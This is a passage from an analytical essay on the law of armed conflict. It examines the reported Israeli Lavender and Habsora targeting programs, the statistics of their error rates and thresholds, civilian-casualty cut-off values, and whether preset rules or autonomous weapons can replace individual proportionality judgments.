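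The officers disagreed about how long this lasted. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior suspects went on for only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. His account is hard to reconcile with a general approval given two weeks into the war. Another said that a few weeks later, around the time ground troops entered Gaza, the lists for tracking people to their homes grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes.

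B. also described two different changes as if they were one. Lowering the cut-off means accepting weaker evidence that someone is a fighter. B. said the army had also at times defined a "Hamas operative" more broadly, and that the program then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. The broader definition changes who counts as an operative, and on the ordinary reading of the law most of the people it added are civilians.

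### What a 10 per cent error means

Abraham's account implies that the 10 per cent error rate means one name in ten on the list was wrong. The figure would be much less informative if it meant that the program had misclassified one person in ten in the population, or had missed one fighter in ten. If 3 per cent of a population are fighters, a program that never flags anyone classifies 97 per cent of people correctly.

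As with launchers and pipe lorries in Harl, the share of wrong names depends heavily on how rare fighters are. The figures below are illustrative, not Israeli data. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. A program correctly flags 80 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

- Members on the list: 80 per cent of 30,000, or 24,000.
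- Other people on the list: 1 per cent of 970,000, or 9,700.
- Share of the list that is wrong: 9,700 out of 33,700, or 29 per cent.

To reduce the error to 10 per cent and still identify 24,000 members, the program could wrongly flag only about 2,700 people, or roughly 0.27 per cent of non-members (about one in 360).

By the same arithmetic, Lavender's reported list of 37,000 contained 33,300 real members if 10 per cent of it was wrong. Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), puts the strength of Hamas's armed wing at 30,000 to 40,000 when the war began, and adds a few thousand for Islamic Jihad. The list would therefore have included about three-quarters of all the fighters in Gaza at the top of that range, and practically all of them at the bottom.

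Israel could have found three-quarters of the operatives, since it had watched a small territory closely for years. But it is hard to believe that it found nearly all of them, when the NSA's program missed half of the couriers it was looking for. Either the 10 per cent error rate did not apply to the list at its longest, or "operative" included many people outside the armed wings. The officers' account gives some reason to suspect both.

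### Why an average hides the worst names

An error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. People with the highest scores are usually the clearest cases, and lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known fighters less. If 5 per cent of the top 20,000 names on a list are wrong and the army then lowers the threshold until the list reaches 37,000, the error rate for the longer list will probably be higher than 5 per cent.

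| Group | Names | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Added by lowering the cut-off | 17,000 | 2,700 | 16% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% |

An officer who knows only the average will think each name has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The chance is about one in six for someone in the added group, and probably higher for people just above the new cut-off. If the staff had taken their sample before the army lowered the threshold, they would have measured an error rate of 5 per cent and learned nothing about the 17,000 people added afterwards.

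Sampling also adds uncertainty. The sample size is given only as "several hundred", but if it was 300 names with an observed error rate of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names on a list of 37,000.

A force could check the added names separately. A new sample of 300 from the 17,000 would contain about 48 wrong names, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. That would be enough to show that this group had a higher error rate than the average. The force would need to repeat the check whenever the cut-off moved. There is no public evidence that the Israeli military did this, though very little is public about any of its sampling.

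A bigger sample would not have solved some other problems:

- **The checkers can be wrong.** They had no independent record of who belonged to Hamas and presumably used Israeli intelligence, some of which the program had used too. If they noticed only half of the wrong names, a sample that appeared 10 per cent wrong would come from a list that was 20 per cent wrong.
- **The labels can be wrong.** A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as a success.
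- **The phone can be wrong.** B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. If nine names in ten are right, and nine in ten of those men still have their phones, only 81 per cent of strikes guided by a phone will be aimed at the right person.

Abraham also describes the sample as measuring affiliation with Hamas in one place and membership of its military wing in another. The first group is much larger, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed teachers and clerks, and only the second comes close to a lawful class of target.

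### Habsora and buildings

Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", does for buildings and other objects roughly what Lavender reportedly does for people. Israel first used it in operations in 2021. The military says the program combines separate data sets and suggests objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. According to the NZ Herald, for example, image recognition could find small changes in years of satellite pictures suggesting that Hamas had buried a launcher on farmland. A former military leader said that this did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets the suggestions, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

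A buried launcher is a military objective by nature, so the analyst mainly has to establish that it is there. Other reported categories are much harder to defend. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, lists tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which it describes as civilian structures that the military attacked to shock people into pressuring Hamas.

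Even if a program identified militants' homes with perfect accuracy, that would not settle whether the homes could lawfully be attacked. A fighter asleep in his flat may be a lawful target, but his living there does not by itself make the block a military objective, and his family and neighbours remain civilians. The category of power targets is itself flawed, because pressure on civilians is not a definite military advantage. The attacker would need another military justification for striking each tower, and a score for the tower's psychological value would not provide one.

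### The Israeli military's account

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (June 2024, last updated 19 October 2026), the IDF calls it "completely false" that the two programs autonomously select targets or that the military uses them unlawfully.

On this account, Lavender is a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about people in armed groups. It is not a list of people the military may attack, and an analyst may not identify someone as a target only because he is in it. A trained analyst must identify each target, a second intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Habsora's suggestions go through the same process.

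The statement adds that the procedures do not permit strikes "on a category basis, without conducting individual assessments per strike". This sentence comes in a passage about weighing military advantage against civilian harm, so its most natural meaning is that commanders must do that weighing for every strike. Out of context, it seems to rule out attacks based on criteria alone. Other parts of the statement require just as clearly that an analyst examine the evidence about the person.

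In an earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one. This appears to conflict with a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, "Colonel Yoav", who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The colonel said that the unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The denial could still be accurate if the tool was a separate program, or if the military uses "identify" only for the analyst's final decision.

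### What would have to be true

| Point in dispute | For the officers' account to hold | For the military's account to hold |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | It rates people, or supplies a program that does | It organises intelligence, and no rating is enough to make someone a target |
| Who examines the evidence | For junior suspects, often nobody | An analyst, for every person, with a second officer's approval |
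| The 20 seconds | No later step asked again whether the man was a fighter | It was one short step among several, or the officers broke the rules |
| Weighing civilian harm | Commanders applied fixed limits | Commanders assessed each strike |

Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), suggests that the military and the officers may both be describing something real. The military explains what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe how people used them in the first weeks of the war. This is plausible, because armies often fall short of their own procedures under pressure.

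The officers' account and the military's statement still don't fully agree. The officers say that the army *authorised* them to rely on the lists, which would itself have been a procedure. The statement describes regulations "in force", so a different rule could have applied in October 2023 and since lapsed. But the military also told Abraham that an analyst must independently examine each target, and told the Guardian that its policy on who counted as a lawful target had not changed during the war.

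Other sources support parts of the officers' account. Sariel's book and the colonel's lecture describe programs much like Lavender, and the NZ Herald's account also mentions a percentage score. The military therefore very likely had a tool for scoring people. But the general approval, the 10 per cent error and the 20-second checks depend on what unnamed officers told reporters. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the systems. It still argues that the number of targets struck makes it less likely that people thoroughly analysed each one.

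### The lawyers and the threshold

Abraham reports that the rules of the military's international law department had governed which senior operatives the army could kill at home. One officer said the department had never before approved such high limits on civilian deaths. The article does not link any lawyer to the score threshold. Public accounts do not establish whether lawyers saw the results of the sample, whether they agreed that 90 per cent was good enough, or whether anyone told them when the threshold changed.

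Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, says that officers set the threshold. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this had been a serious decision to make at such a low level.

The lawyers may have approved "members of Hamas's armed wing" as a class and left the score to intelligence staff as a question of fact. That would be a natural way to divide the work, but the threshold also determines how much doubt the force accepts before it kills someone, which is partly a legal question. If the lawyers never discussed the threshold, data scientists and target officers made that decision without them. Whoever lowered it probably also helped to plan the attacks that followed, much like the engineer who set the program's features in Harl.

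Lawyers would have had little time to make up for this by studying each target closely. Elliott calculates from Israeli announcements that the air force struck 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty for this work at any time. Each would have had under 17 minutes per target. These strikes came before the reported general approval, and no published figure shows how many involved Lavender.

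Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied to Elliott that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, and that doing so may not be possible in a large war. Cox had taken part in thousands of these reviews and had sometimes prevented a mistake that would have killed civilians. Cox is right about the law. But if no lawyer looks at a name, it matters more whether an analyst did, and the officers and the military disagree about that.

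Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics whom Elliott cites, say the programs are used only at a very early stage, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject them. If recommendations about junior suspects were also reviewed in this way in October 2023, the most serious allegation is wrong.

### A score and the presumption of civilian status

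Human Rights Watch argues that a program like Lavender reverses the presumption of civilian status, because it assigns everyone a degree of suspicion based on behaviour that is often innocent. That goes too far if analysts use the score only to choose whose file to open, since intelligence services have always looked at people who turned out to be harmless. The argument is much stronger if a high score is enough to end any doubt about someone's status.

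A score would often satisfy Norway's more-likely-than-not test. In the illustration above, a name in the added group was about 84 per cent likely to be right, which passes easily. The list that was 29 per cent wrong, and included 9,700 civilians, also passes. A percentage for a group may not count as evidence about one man in it. Even if it does, the test would stop very few attacks based on a score, so most of the protection has to come from the duty to verify.

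Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in either program. He thinks they could help a force verify targets by bringing together information that an analyst might miss, and that failing to use them might in some circumstances even breach the duty to take feasible precautions. He also thinks critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context, since reviewing Lavender's output is only one step among several. But he says in the Lieber Institute article that he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses the programs, and he largely follows the military's description of them. He calls reports that analysts accept the output without further assessment "especially troubling".

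One of Schmitt's distinctions counts against the practice the officers describe. Schmitt writes that a force can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying someone who is suspected of taking part in hostilities and is not fighting at the time takes far more effort. A man at home with his family at night is not visibly doing anything military, so if the reason for attacking him is his membership of an armed group, the evidence for it has to come from his file.

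Andersin concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that this kind of check cannot satisfy the principle of distinction, even if officers did it only occasionally. That is correct, although the length of the check matters less than what it examines. Twenty seconds could be enough to review a clear video of a man firing a rocket, but listening for a male voice would be inadequate even if it took an hour. Andersin also argues that if the military knew there was no way to identify civilian men whom the program had marked by mistake, continuing to use the program without safeguards was unlawful.

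Some recent critics object to the program itself. The German news site *netzpolitik.org* introduced its 2026 interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, by reporting that an analysis had shown that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Schmitt's view that legality depends on use is sounder for a database that analysts search for leads. But if Lavender's makers did train it to treat civil defence workers as fighters, part of the fault existed before any officer saw a name, and the military could not fix it just by telling officers to respect the score threshold.

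Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". If the officers are right, the military came closer to making one decision about the whole list than 37,000 individual assessments, and the later check on each target covered only whether the target was a man. The list looked like individual assessments because every line had a name and a score.

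An intelligence officer who defended the practice told Abraham that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. This is the best argument for relying on the score, because the law requires only what is feasible. At half an hour per file, a hundred analysts working eight-hour shifts would have needed about 23 days to read all 37,000. The army also needed analysts for other work, and Hamas's fighters endangered its troops in the meantime. But the army reportedly waited for these men to come home, so most of them were not fleeting targets like the lorry in Harl. It could have begun with the highest scores and left everyone else alone until an analyst had read their file.

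## Civilian harm limits set in advance for a class of target

The Israeli officers who described Lavender also described a limit on how many civilians a strike could kill for each kind of target. American forces used similar limits for years, and much more is public about how theirs worked.

### The American cut-off value

Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians it would harm. The US military calls this collateral damage estimation. Analysts study who is usually near the target and when, planners work out what different weapons would do there, and software does some of the calculation. The planners then recommend ways to reduce the harm.

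Commanders compared this estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, a commander whose strike would probably kill more civilians than the cut-off had to ask a higher authority for approval, which could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president.

The number therefore determined who held target engagement authority. With a cut-off of five, the officer on duty could approve a strike estimated to kill four civilians but needed approval from someone more senior if the estimate was six. The estimate alone did not determine whether the strike was proportionate. A general might lawfully accept six deaths to stop an imminent offensive, while the officer might break the law by accepting four to kill one sentry.

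The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said that the limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

Gersten traces the idea to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. Some months later, the regional headquarters held a conference to set numbers in advance. Gersten says the main purpose was to hold off lawyers and other second-guessers. With a limit of six, the commander could have fired without settling who the four people were. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests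 that some people wanted a number because it would give them permission to strike.

The referral upwards could also be a formality. Gersten recalled waking Lloyd Austin, then the regional commander, to ask for a value of 15, and said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. By his account, then, the extra approval never stopped a strike. Gersten saw Austin's deference as a return to the ordinary law, under which a trained commander judges proportionality.

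The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who advises the Dutch group PAX, said a wider programme of training, planning, investigation and redress had replaced them. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reported new department-wide rules on civilian harm in December 2023.

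Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the replacement programme in 2025 and lowered the level of command that must authorise lethal force. Rose and Allam (2026) write in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the resulting criticism might lead to a partial restoration of the programme.

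### What the estimate leaves out

A limit on civilian harm does little good if the estimate of harm is wrong. Garlasco said that planners in 2003 had used old Iraqi census figures, and that the military did not check its predictions against the actual deaths, partly because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, also found that predicted and actual harm differed, and wanted statistics on how well the tools worked. The Pentagon replied that isolating the effect of one tool was generally impractical because so many things affect civilian deaths. Keeping such records has probably become harder since. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database along with civilian protection staff.

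On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the military's investigator concluded that he would have refused if he had known. Even a limit of zero expected civilian deaths does not rule out a strike like this, because the commander expects none.

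A count of deaths also leaves out other harm that the law covers. Gillard (2018), writing for the British think tank Chatham House, includes injury, disease and damage to civilian property and the environment, and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm. A strike on a pumping station could leave a town without clean water even if it killed nobody.

### The figures reported for Gaza

Three news investigations produced most of the published Israeli figures. +972 and Local Call published their figures in April 2024, and Common Dreams notes that the one for junior operatives came from two of the officers. The Washington Post's investigation, which the NZ Herald carried, quotes a former legal adviser and Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and published its account in December 2024.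 Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* and The Jerusalem Post summarised the Times account.

| Period | Target | Civilians a strike could reportedly put at risk | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | High-level militant | 1 | Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser, in the NZ Herald |
| Before October 2023 | Not specified | 5 on some occasions, rarely 10 | The New York Times, in The Jerusalem Post |
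| First weeks of the war | Junior Hamas operative | 15 or 20 | +972 and Local Call, in Common Dreams |
| First weeks of the war | Senior Hamas official | More than 100 | +972 and Local Call, in Common Dreams |
| During the war | Low-level Hamas member | About 15 | Breaking the Silence, in the NZ Herald |
| From 7 October 2023 | A wide range of military targets | Up to 20 | The New York Times, in Reuters |
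| From November 2023 | Low-level targets | Half the earlier number | The New York Times, in Reuters |

The accounts differ most about senior targets. The New York Times reported that the high command had on a few occasions knowingly put as many as 100 civilians at risk, while +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* refers to hundreds of civilians for one man. The accounts agree closely on a limit of 15 to 20 civilians for junior fighters, but they may not be independent, because some of the same soldiers may have spoken to more than one group of reporters. The military told The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, and that it had consistently used lawful means and methods.

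The IDF's main reply to claims about fixed limits is in its statement on its data tools, where it says that commanders must assess the expected advantage and the expected civilian harm "in relation to each specific strike, and not categorically", using all reasonably available information. According to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), the military also said in April 2024 that it does not strike when it expects excessive harm.

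This reply is compatible with much of the reporting. Reuters' summary says the order gave mid-ranking officers *authority* to approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. That resembles an American cut-off value, and an officer with such authority could still have weighed each strike. +972 reported that killing 15 or 20 civilians was *permissible* for each junior operative, which sounds as if the weighing had already happened. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what officers did when an estimate was under the limit, and there is little public evidence about that. One soldier told The Washington Post that commanders accepted the deaths of family members whom they could see in photographs of the home. This shows that the commanders knew about the harm, but it doesn't show how they weighed it.

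The death tolls do not settle the question either. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the group, which monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That is good evidence that strikes on this scale were common. But the toll would be the same if a commander had misjudged the likely harm from a strike or had not assessed it at all.

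The military also reportedly removed a cap on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, which may have mattered as much as the limit on each strike. With no daily cap, officers could approve 100 strikes that each put 14 civilians at risk, endangering 1,400 in total, without exceeding a limit of 15 per strike.

It also often relied on what The New York Times called a crude statistical model, based mainly on mobile phone use, instead of watching each building closely. Suppose four-fifths of the phones in a district have gone, and a model of this kind applies that fraction to the residents of every building. Its estimate for a block that used to house fifty people would be ten. If three displaced families, twenty people in all, had moved in with those ten, there would be thirty. The officer would see an estimate well under a limit of fifteen, although the building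 held twice that many people.

### A ceiling or a permission

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of AP I compares the expected civilian harm with the "concrete and direct" military advantage, and both change from one strike to the next. The harm depends on who is near the target at the time and what weapon the attacker uses. The advantage depends on what the target contributes to the fighting and what the attacker is trying to do.

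Suppose the army in Harl sets a limit of 15 civilian deaths for any strike on a junior fighter. One junior fighter is alone in a field post, reporting convoys to the rocket crews. The nearest farmhouse is half a mile away, so the army expects a strike to kill no civilians. Another junior fighter is asleep in a full apartment block, where it expects a strike to kill 14.

If the limit is a ceiling, it only allows the officer on duty to decide both cases without calling a general. The officer can decide quickly about the field post. For the apartment block, the officer has to ask what killing this man tonight would achieve, and whether 14 deaths are too many for that gain. If the target will be alone at his own post by six in the morning, bombing the block kills his neighbours to reach him only a few hours sooner.

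If the limit is a permission, the officer approves a strike expected to kill 14 civilians because the limit is 15. Nobody has compared those deaths with any military advantage, because the limit is based on the target's rank, which is the same whether he is directing rockets or asleep.

The second practice has a reasonable defence. A headquarters might say that it has already weighed military advantage against civilian harm, because wearing down the enemy's infantry is worth about the same whichever infantryman dies. Bohrer and Osiel argue that judgments about proportionality necessarily differ between the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war, and a headquarters may well understand the value of attrition better than a duty officer does.

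But a judgment made for a whole class has to hold for every target in it, including the one for which it is hardest to justify. The headquarters would have to believe that 15 civilian deaths are not excessive even for the least useful junior fighter on the list, at a time when there is little fighting. Few commanders would want to defend that in court. Even if the judgment were correct, the officer would still have a separate duty to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, such as considering a smaller bomb or a better time, even when the estimate of civilian deaths is well under the limit.

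Whoever sets the number also assumes that the man is a fighter. If he was wrongly included on a list like the one attributed to Lavender, killing him brings no military advantage, and any civilian deaths are excessive.

A ratio for the war as a whole cannot replace this assessment either. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) interprets remarks by an Israeli spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, as meaning that two civilian deaths for every enemy combatant were proportionate. The article acknowledges that he may have meant the proportionality of Israel's self-defence, which falls under a different rule. An average of two to one could include many strikes like the one on the field post and a few that were plainly excessive.

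### The case for a number

The legal test is vague, which makes a numerical limit attractive. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls the test "singularly subjective and indeterminate". Two officers on successive shifts could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same apartment block, whereas under a limit of three both would have to refer the decision upwards.

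A numerical limit also restrains the subordinate most willing to strike. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a limit, or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss before a campaign what civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits meant better outcomes for civilians, because senior leaders send a clear message when they set a limit of one or five.

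David Deptula, a retired American general, objects that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and can prolong a war, giving a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. That is a real drawback, but a commander with a good reason could ask for an exception. A limit set too high is a more serious problem. Far fewer strikes are referred to a senior officer under a limit of 20 than under a limit of one, so the higher limit does little to restrain anyone, and subordinates may think their superiors consider that level of harm normal.

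A civilian harm limit works best when it is set low and any strike expected to exceed it gets a second review by someone who might refuse it. The limit depends on honest estimates. If it is set at 15, an analyst whose commander wants a strike has a reason to report 14 people in a building instead of 16.

### When the weapon chooses the target

An officer with a limit of 15 at least knows which building is about to be hit, while someone who launches an autonomous weapon into the Harl valley does not. Sari argues that neither the harm nor the advantage can be assessed without knowing the actual target's nature, function, location and immediate surroundings. Sari also holds that the proportionality rule covers only attacks on a specific military objective, so it does not apply until the weapon has selected one. The ICRC says the user should assess every possible strike when activating the weapon.

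Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, would accept a calculation made at the planning stage only for weapons that do not loiter and are programmed for deliberate missions. The army could make that calculation in advance for the rocket store in the disused dairy, but not for a launcher that a weapon happens to find beside a house.

For the launcher, that leaves Sari's three options after the weapon is activated: a person weighs the harm using the weapon's data, the weapon weighs it, or the weapon breaks off the attack.

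An engineer could try to automate the proportionality judgment by giving the weapon a casualty limit, such as attacking a launcher if the camera counts fewer than five people nearby. The weapon would only count people, without comparing the expected harm with the military advantage of the attack, so it would hit a launcher that was out of ammunition beside four children as readily as one that was about to fire on a town.

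A weapon that breaks off every attack that would endanger civilians has a civilian harm limit of zero. Low-level American commanders under Obama had a similar limit, but they could request an exception, which is impossible for a weapon that is out of contact. Such a weapon could not attack a launcher about to fire on a town if a single farmer was standing beside the launcher. It would still attack if its sensors failed to detect the farmer under trees. Sari points out that avoiding all damage to civilian property would be harder than avoiding harm to people.

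## Whether a general rule can replace individual judgment

A casualty limit replaces a judgment about one strike with a number that somebody chose months earlier. Legal theorists have long argued about this kind of exchange, mostly over ordinary matters such as speed limits. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, because it settles nearly every case in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because it leaves the driver, and perhaps later a judge, to decide what was reasonable on a wet night outside a school.

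In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice as largely a question of cost. Rules are expensive to write because someone has to think through the cases beforehand, while standards are expensive to use because everyone who applies one has to work out what it means. A rule is therefore most worth writing when the same situation recurs often, as with forty lorries in a month.

The drawback is that a rule fits some cases badly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the customers. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out a well-behaved dog, and under-inclusive, since it lets in a screaming child. Similarly, the Harl rule covers a wrecked launcher on its way to the scrap dealer and misses rockets hidden in a milk tanker, even if the crews see both vehicles clearly.

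Adding detail to a rule helps up to a point. Kaplow distinguishes when the law settles a question from how detailed the answer is, so a rule can have as many exceptions as its writers like. Software makes complicated rules easy to use, because a program can apply three thousand exceptions when a drone crew can't keep thirty in mind. But somebody still has to think of the exceptions or find examples from which a program can learn them.

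### Turning standards into rules

Targeting law consists mostly of standards, such as "definite", "feasible" and "excessive". Townley finds that even its apparent rules contain standards. The ban on attacking civilian objects sounds absolute, but what counts as a civilian object depends on the circumstances.

States could have chosen a fixed rule. The ICRC's 1956 draft would have confined damage in towns to the immediate surroundings of the target, and some people suggested a limit of 300 metres. When Sweden proposed similar wording for AP I, other states preferred to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. States did adopt flat rules on some other issues. For example, France wanted only to limit reprisals, but the treaty bans them outright against civilians.

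The Yugoslavia tribunal once used a fixed distance to judge whether attacks were lawful. In 2011 it convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina over, among other things, the shelling of towns in August 1995. The trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military objective as unlawful attacks. By Townley's account, 4.5 per cent of the attacks fell outside that distance, and the judges inferred from them that the attackers had meant to break the law. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre measure because the trial judges had not shown where it came from, and they acquitted Gotovina.

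Approving criteria also settles in advance what the treaty left open, but only for one force and one campaign. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that software makes this unavoidable because programmers have to turn qualitative judgments into quantities. A preset level of probability is then likely to replace a commander's reasonable belief. The rules below are ones Vestner describes as possible, paired with invented cases that they would get wrong.

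| Open term | Possible rule | A case it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about an object | Attack only at 80 per cent certainty or more | A launcher at 75 per cent, seconds from firing on a town |
| Direct participation | A list of acts defined beforehand | A driver who does not know that there are rockets under the load |
| Surrender | Weapon down and hands raised, or a white flag | A man pinned under rubble who cannot raise his hands |
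| Feasible precautions | Skip a measure that is under 20 per cent likely to work and conflicts with military needs | A warning with a one-in-ten chance of emptying a block of 200 people |
| Excessive harm | Numerical weights for harm and advantage | A strike that cuts off a town's water, if nobody gave that a weight |

Vestner compares the list of acts to signature strikes, and expects programs either to ignore a person's intent or to infer it from behaviour. Vestner also thinks soldiers who use no AI will come to use the same numbers, since one definition of doubt is simpler for an army than two. That could make the law more predictable, but it could also turn a figure an engineer needed for a program into the working definition of doubt, although no state had agreed to that reading of the treaty.

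How far a general rule restrains an attacker depends on who writes it. In 1956 the ICRC defended its list of military objectives by arguing that the attacker should not be the only judge of military advantage "in the tense atmosphere of war". A list that many states have agreed on restrains an attacker's headquarters as well as its crews, whereas a criterion the attacker writes for itself restrains only the crews, because headquarters can change it.

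### What a rule does better

The Harl rule is consistent and quick to apply, and it was written at a desk by people who had time to ask questions. A crew in the eleventh hour of a shift, by contrast, may be tired, frightened or angry about a friend who died that morning. Defenders of autonomous weapons emphasize such failings. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller suggest that the debate tends to play down the limitations of human soldiers.

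An underrated advantage of a general rule is that a force can test it before anyone fires. The staff in Harl could apply their rule to a month of recorded video, send people to check what each lorry was carrying, and count the mistakes. No one can test in the same way how a particular lieutenant will judge a particular lorry in April.

Testing also makes it harder to excuse a bad rule. Townley draws on the criminal law's idea of recklessness to propose judging some kinds of attack beforehand by their risk of being unlawful. The proposal concerns weapons that cannot be aimed well enough, and Townley treats strikes based on faulty information as a separate problem, but the idea also suits targeting criteria fairly well. If a headquarters has tested its rule, knows that half the matches will be farmers during the irrigation season, and issues it anyway, it can hardly claim that the resulting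 strikes on farmers were unforeseeable.

### What a rule does worse

A mistake in a rule recurs every time someone applies it. By contrast, suppose forty farmers drive past in lorries carrying pipes, and a different crew judges each lorry. If each crew has an independent one-in-ten chance of mistaking the lorry for a launcher, the crews will hit four farmers on average, and the chance that they hit ten or more is about one in 200.

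Now suppose the crews follow a rule that has a one-in-ten chance of being based on a false belief, such as that only the enemy uses a certain kind of trailer. The average is still four farmers hit, but there is a nine-in-ten chance of hitting none and a one-in-ten chance of hitting all forty. Because of this correlated error, an average error rate can look tolerable while the worst case is a disaster. Adding crews does not help if they all apply the same false belief.

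Human judgments are correlated too, since crews share training, intelligence files and rumours. The reviewers who kept revalidating the school in Minab seem to have repeated one another's mistake. A mistake in a rule is easier to correct once someone finds it, because one amendment changes every later strike, whereas forty crews with different bad habits all need retraining. So a rule is safest where someone inspects the results of the early strikes before allowing the later ones.

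It is unclear how the law should treat the cumulative harm of repeated attacks. In *Kupreškić* (2000), trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks might be unlawful in their cumulative effect when the incidental harm to civilians makes the legality of each one doubtful. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia objected that individually lawful attacks do not add up to a crime. The committee's view fits better with a law that assesses each attack separately. But under a rule that allows every strike to come close to the legal limit, no one may ever have to justify the total harm to civilians.

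Rules also go out of date as circumstances change. The approved features stand in for the facts that make a target lawful, and they can stop matching those facts even when the rule's wording stays the same, as happened in Harl when the farmers began relaying their channels.

An enemy can make a targeting rule less accurate more quickly. Forty burnt-out lorries are enough for the rocket crews to work out roughly what the drones are looking for. They might then move their launchers in closed cattle trucks, or send out decoys so that the drones waste missiles. They might also persuade farmers to carry pipe under military tarpaulins, which would be illegal but might be useful as propaganda. A rule that was accurate in January could be missing most of the launchers by June while still hitting farmers. People who judge each target individually are harder to exploit in this way because they are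 less predictable, but this also makes them inconsistent.

### Whether officials may bind themselves in advance

Most of these faults could shrink as the rules improve. So could the critics' core objection to autonomous weapons as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) summarises it, which is that computers lack the judgment to tell lawful from unlawful targets reliably. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, make an argument that would survive such improvements. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented it to a CCW meeting in Geneva:

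1. Most modern wars set a state against armed groups in places without an accountable government, so the attacking state has something like an official's power over the people who live there.
2. Administrative law requires officials who have discretion to consider each case, and forbids them to "fetter" that discretion by deciding all cases in advance.
3. The duty of constant care in AP I should therefore mean exercising discretion up to the last moment before firing.
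4. A weapon that runs on a preset program cannot exercise discretion, so anyone who leaves the final decision to one has fettered their own.

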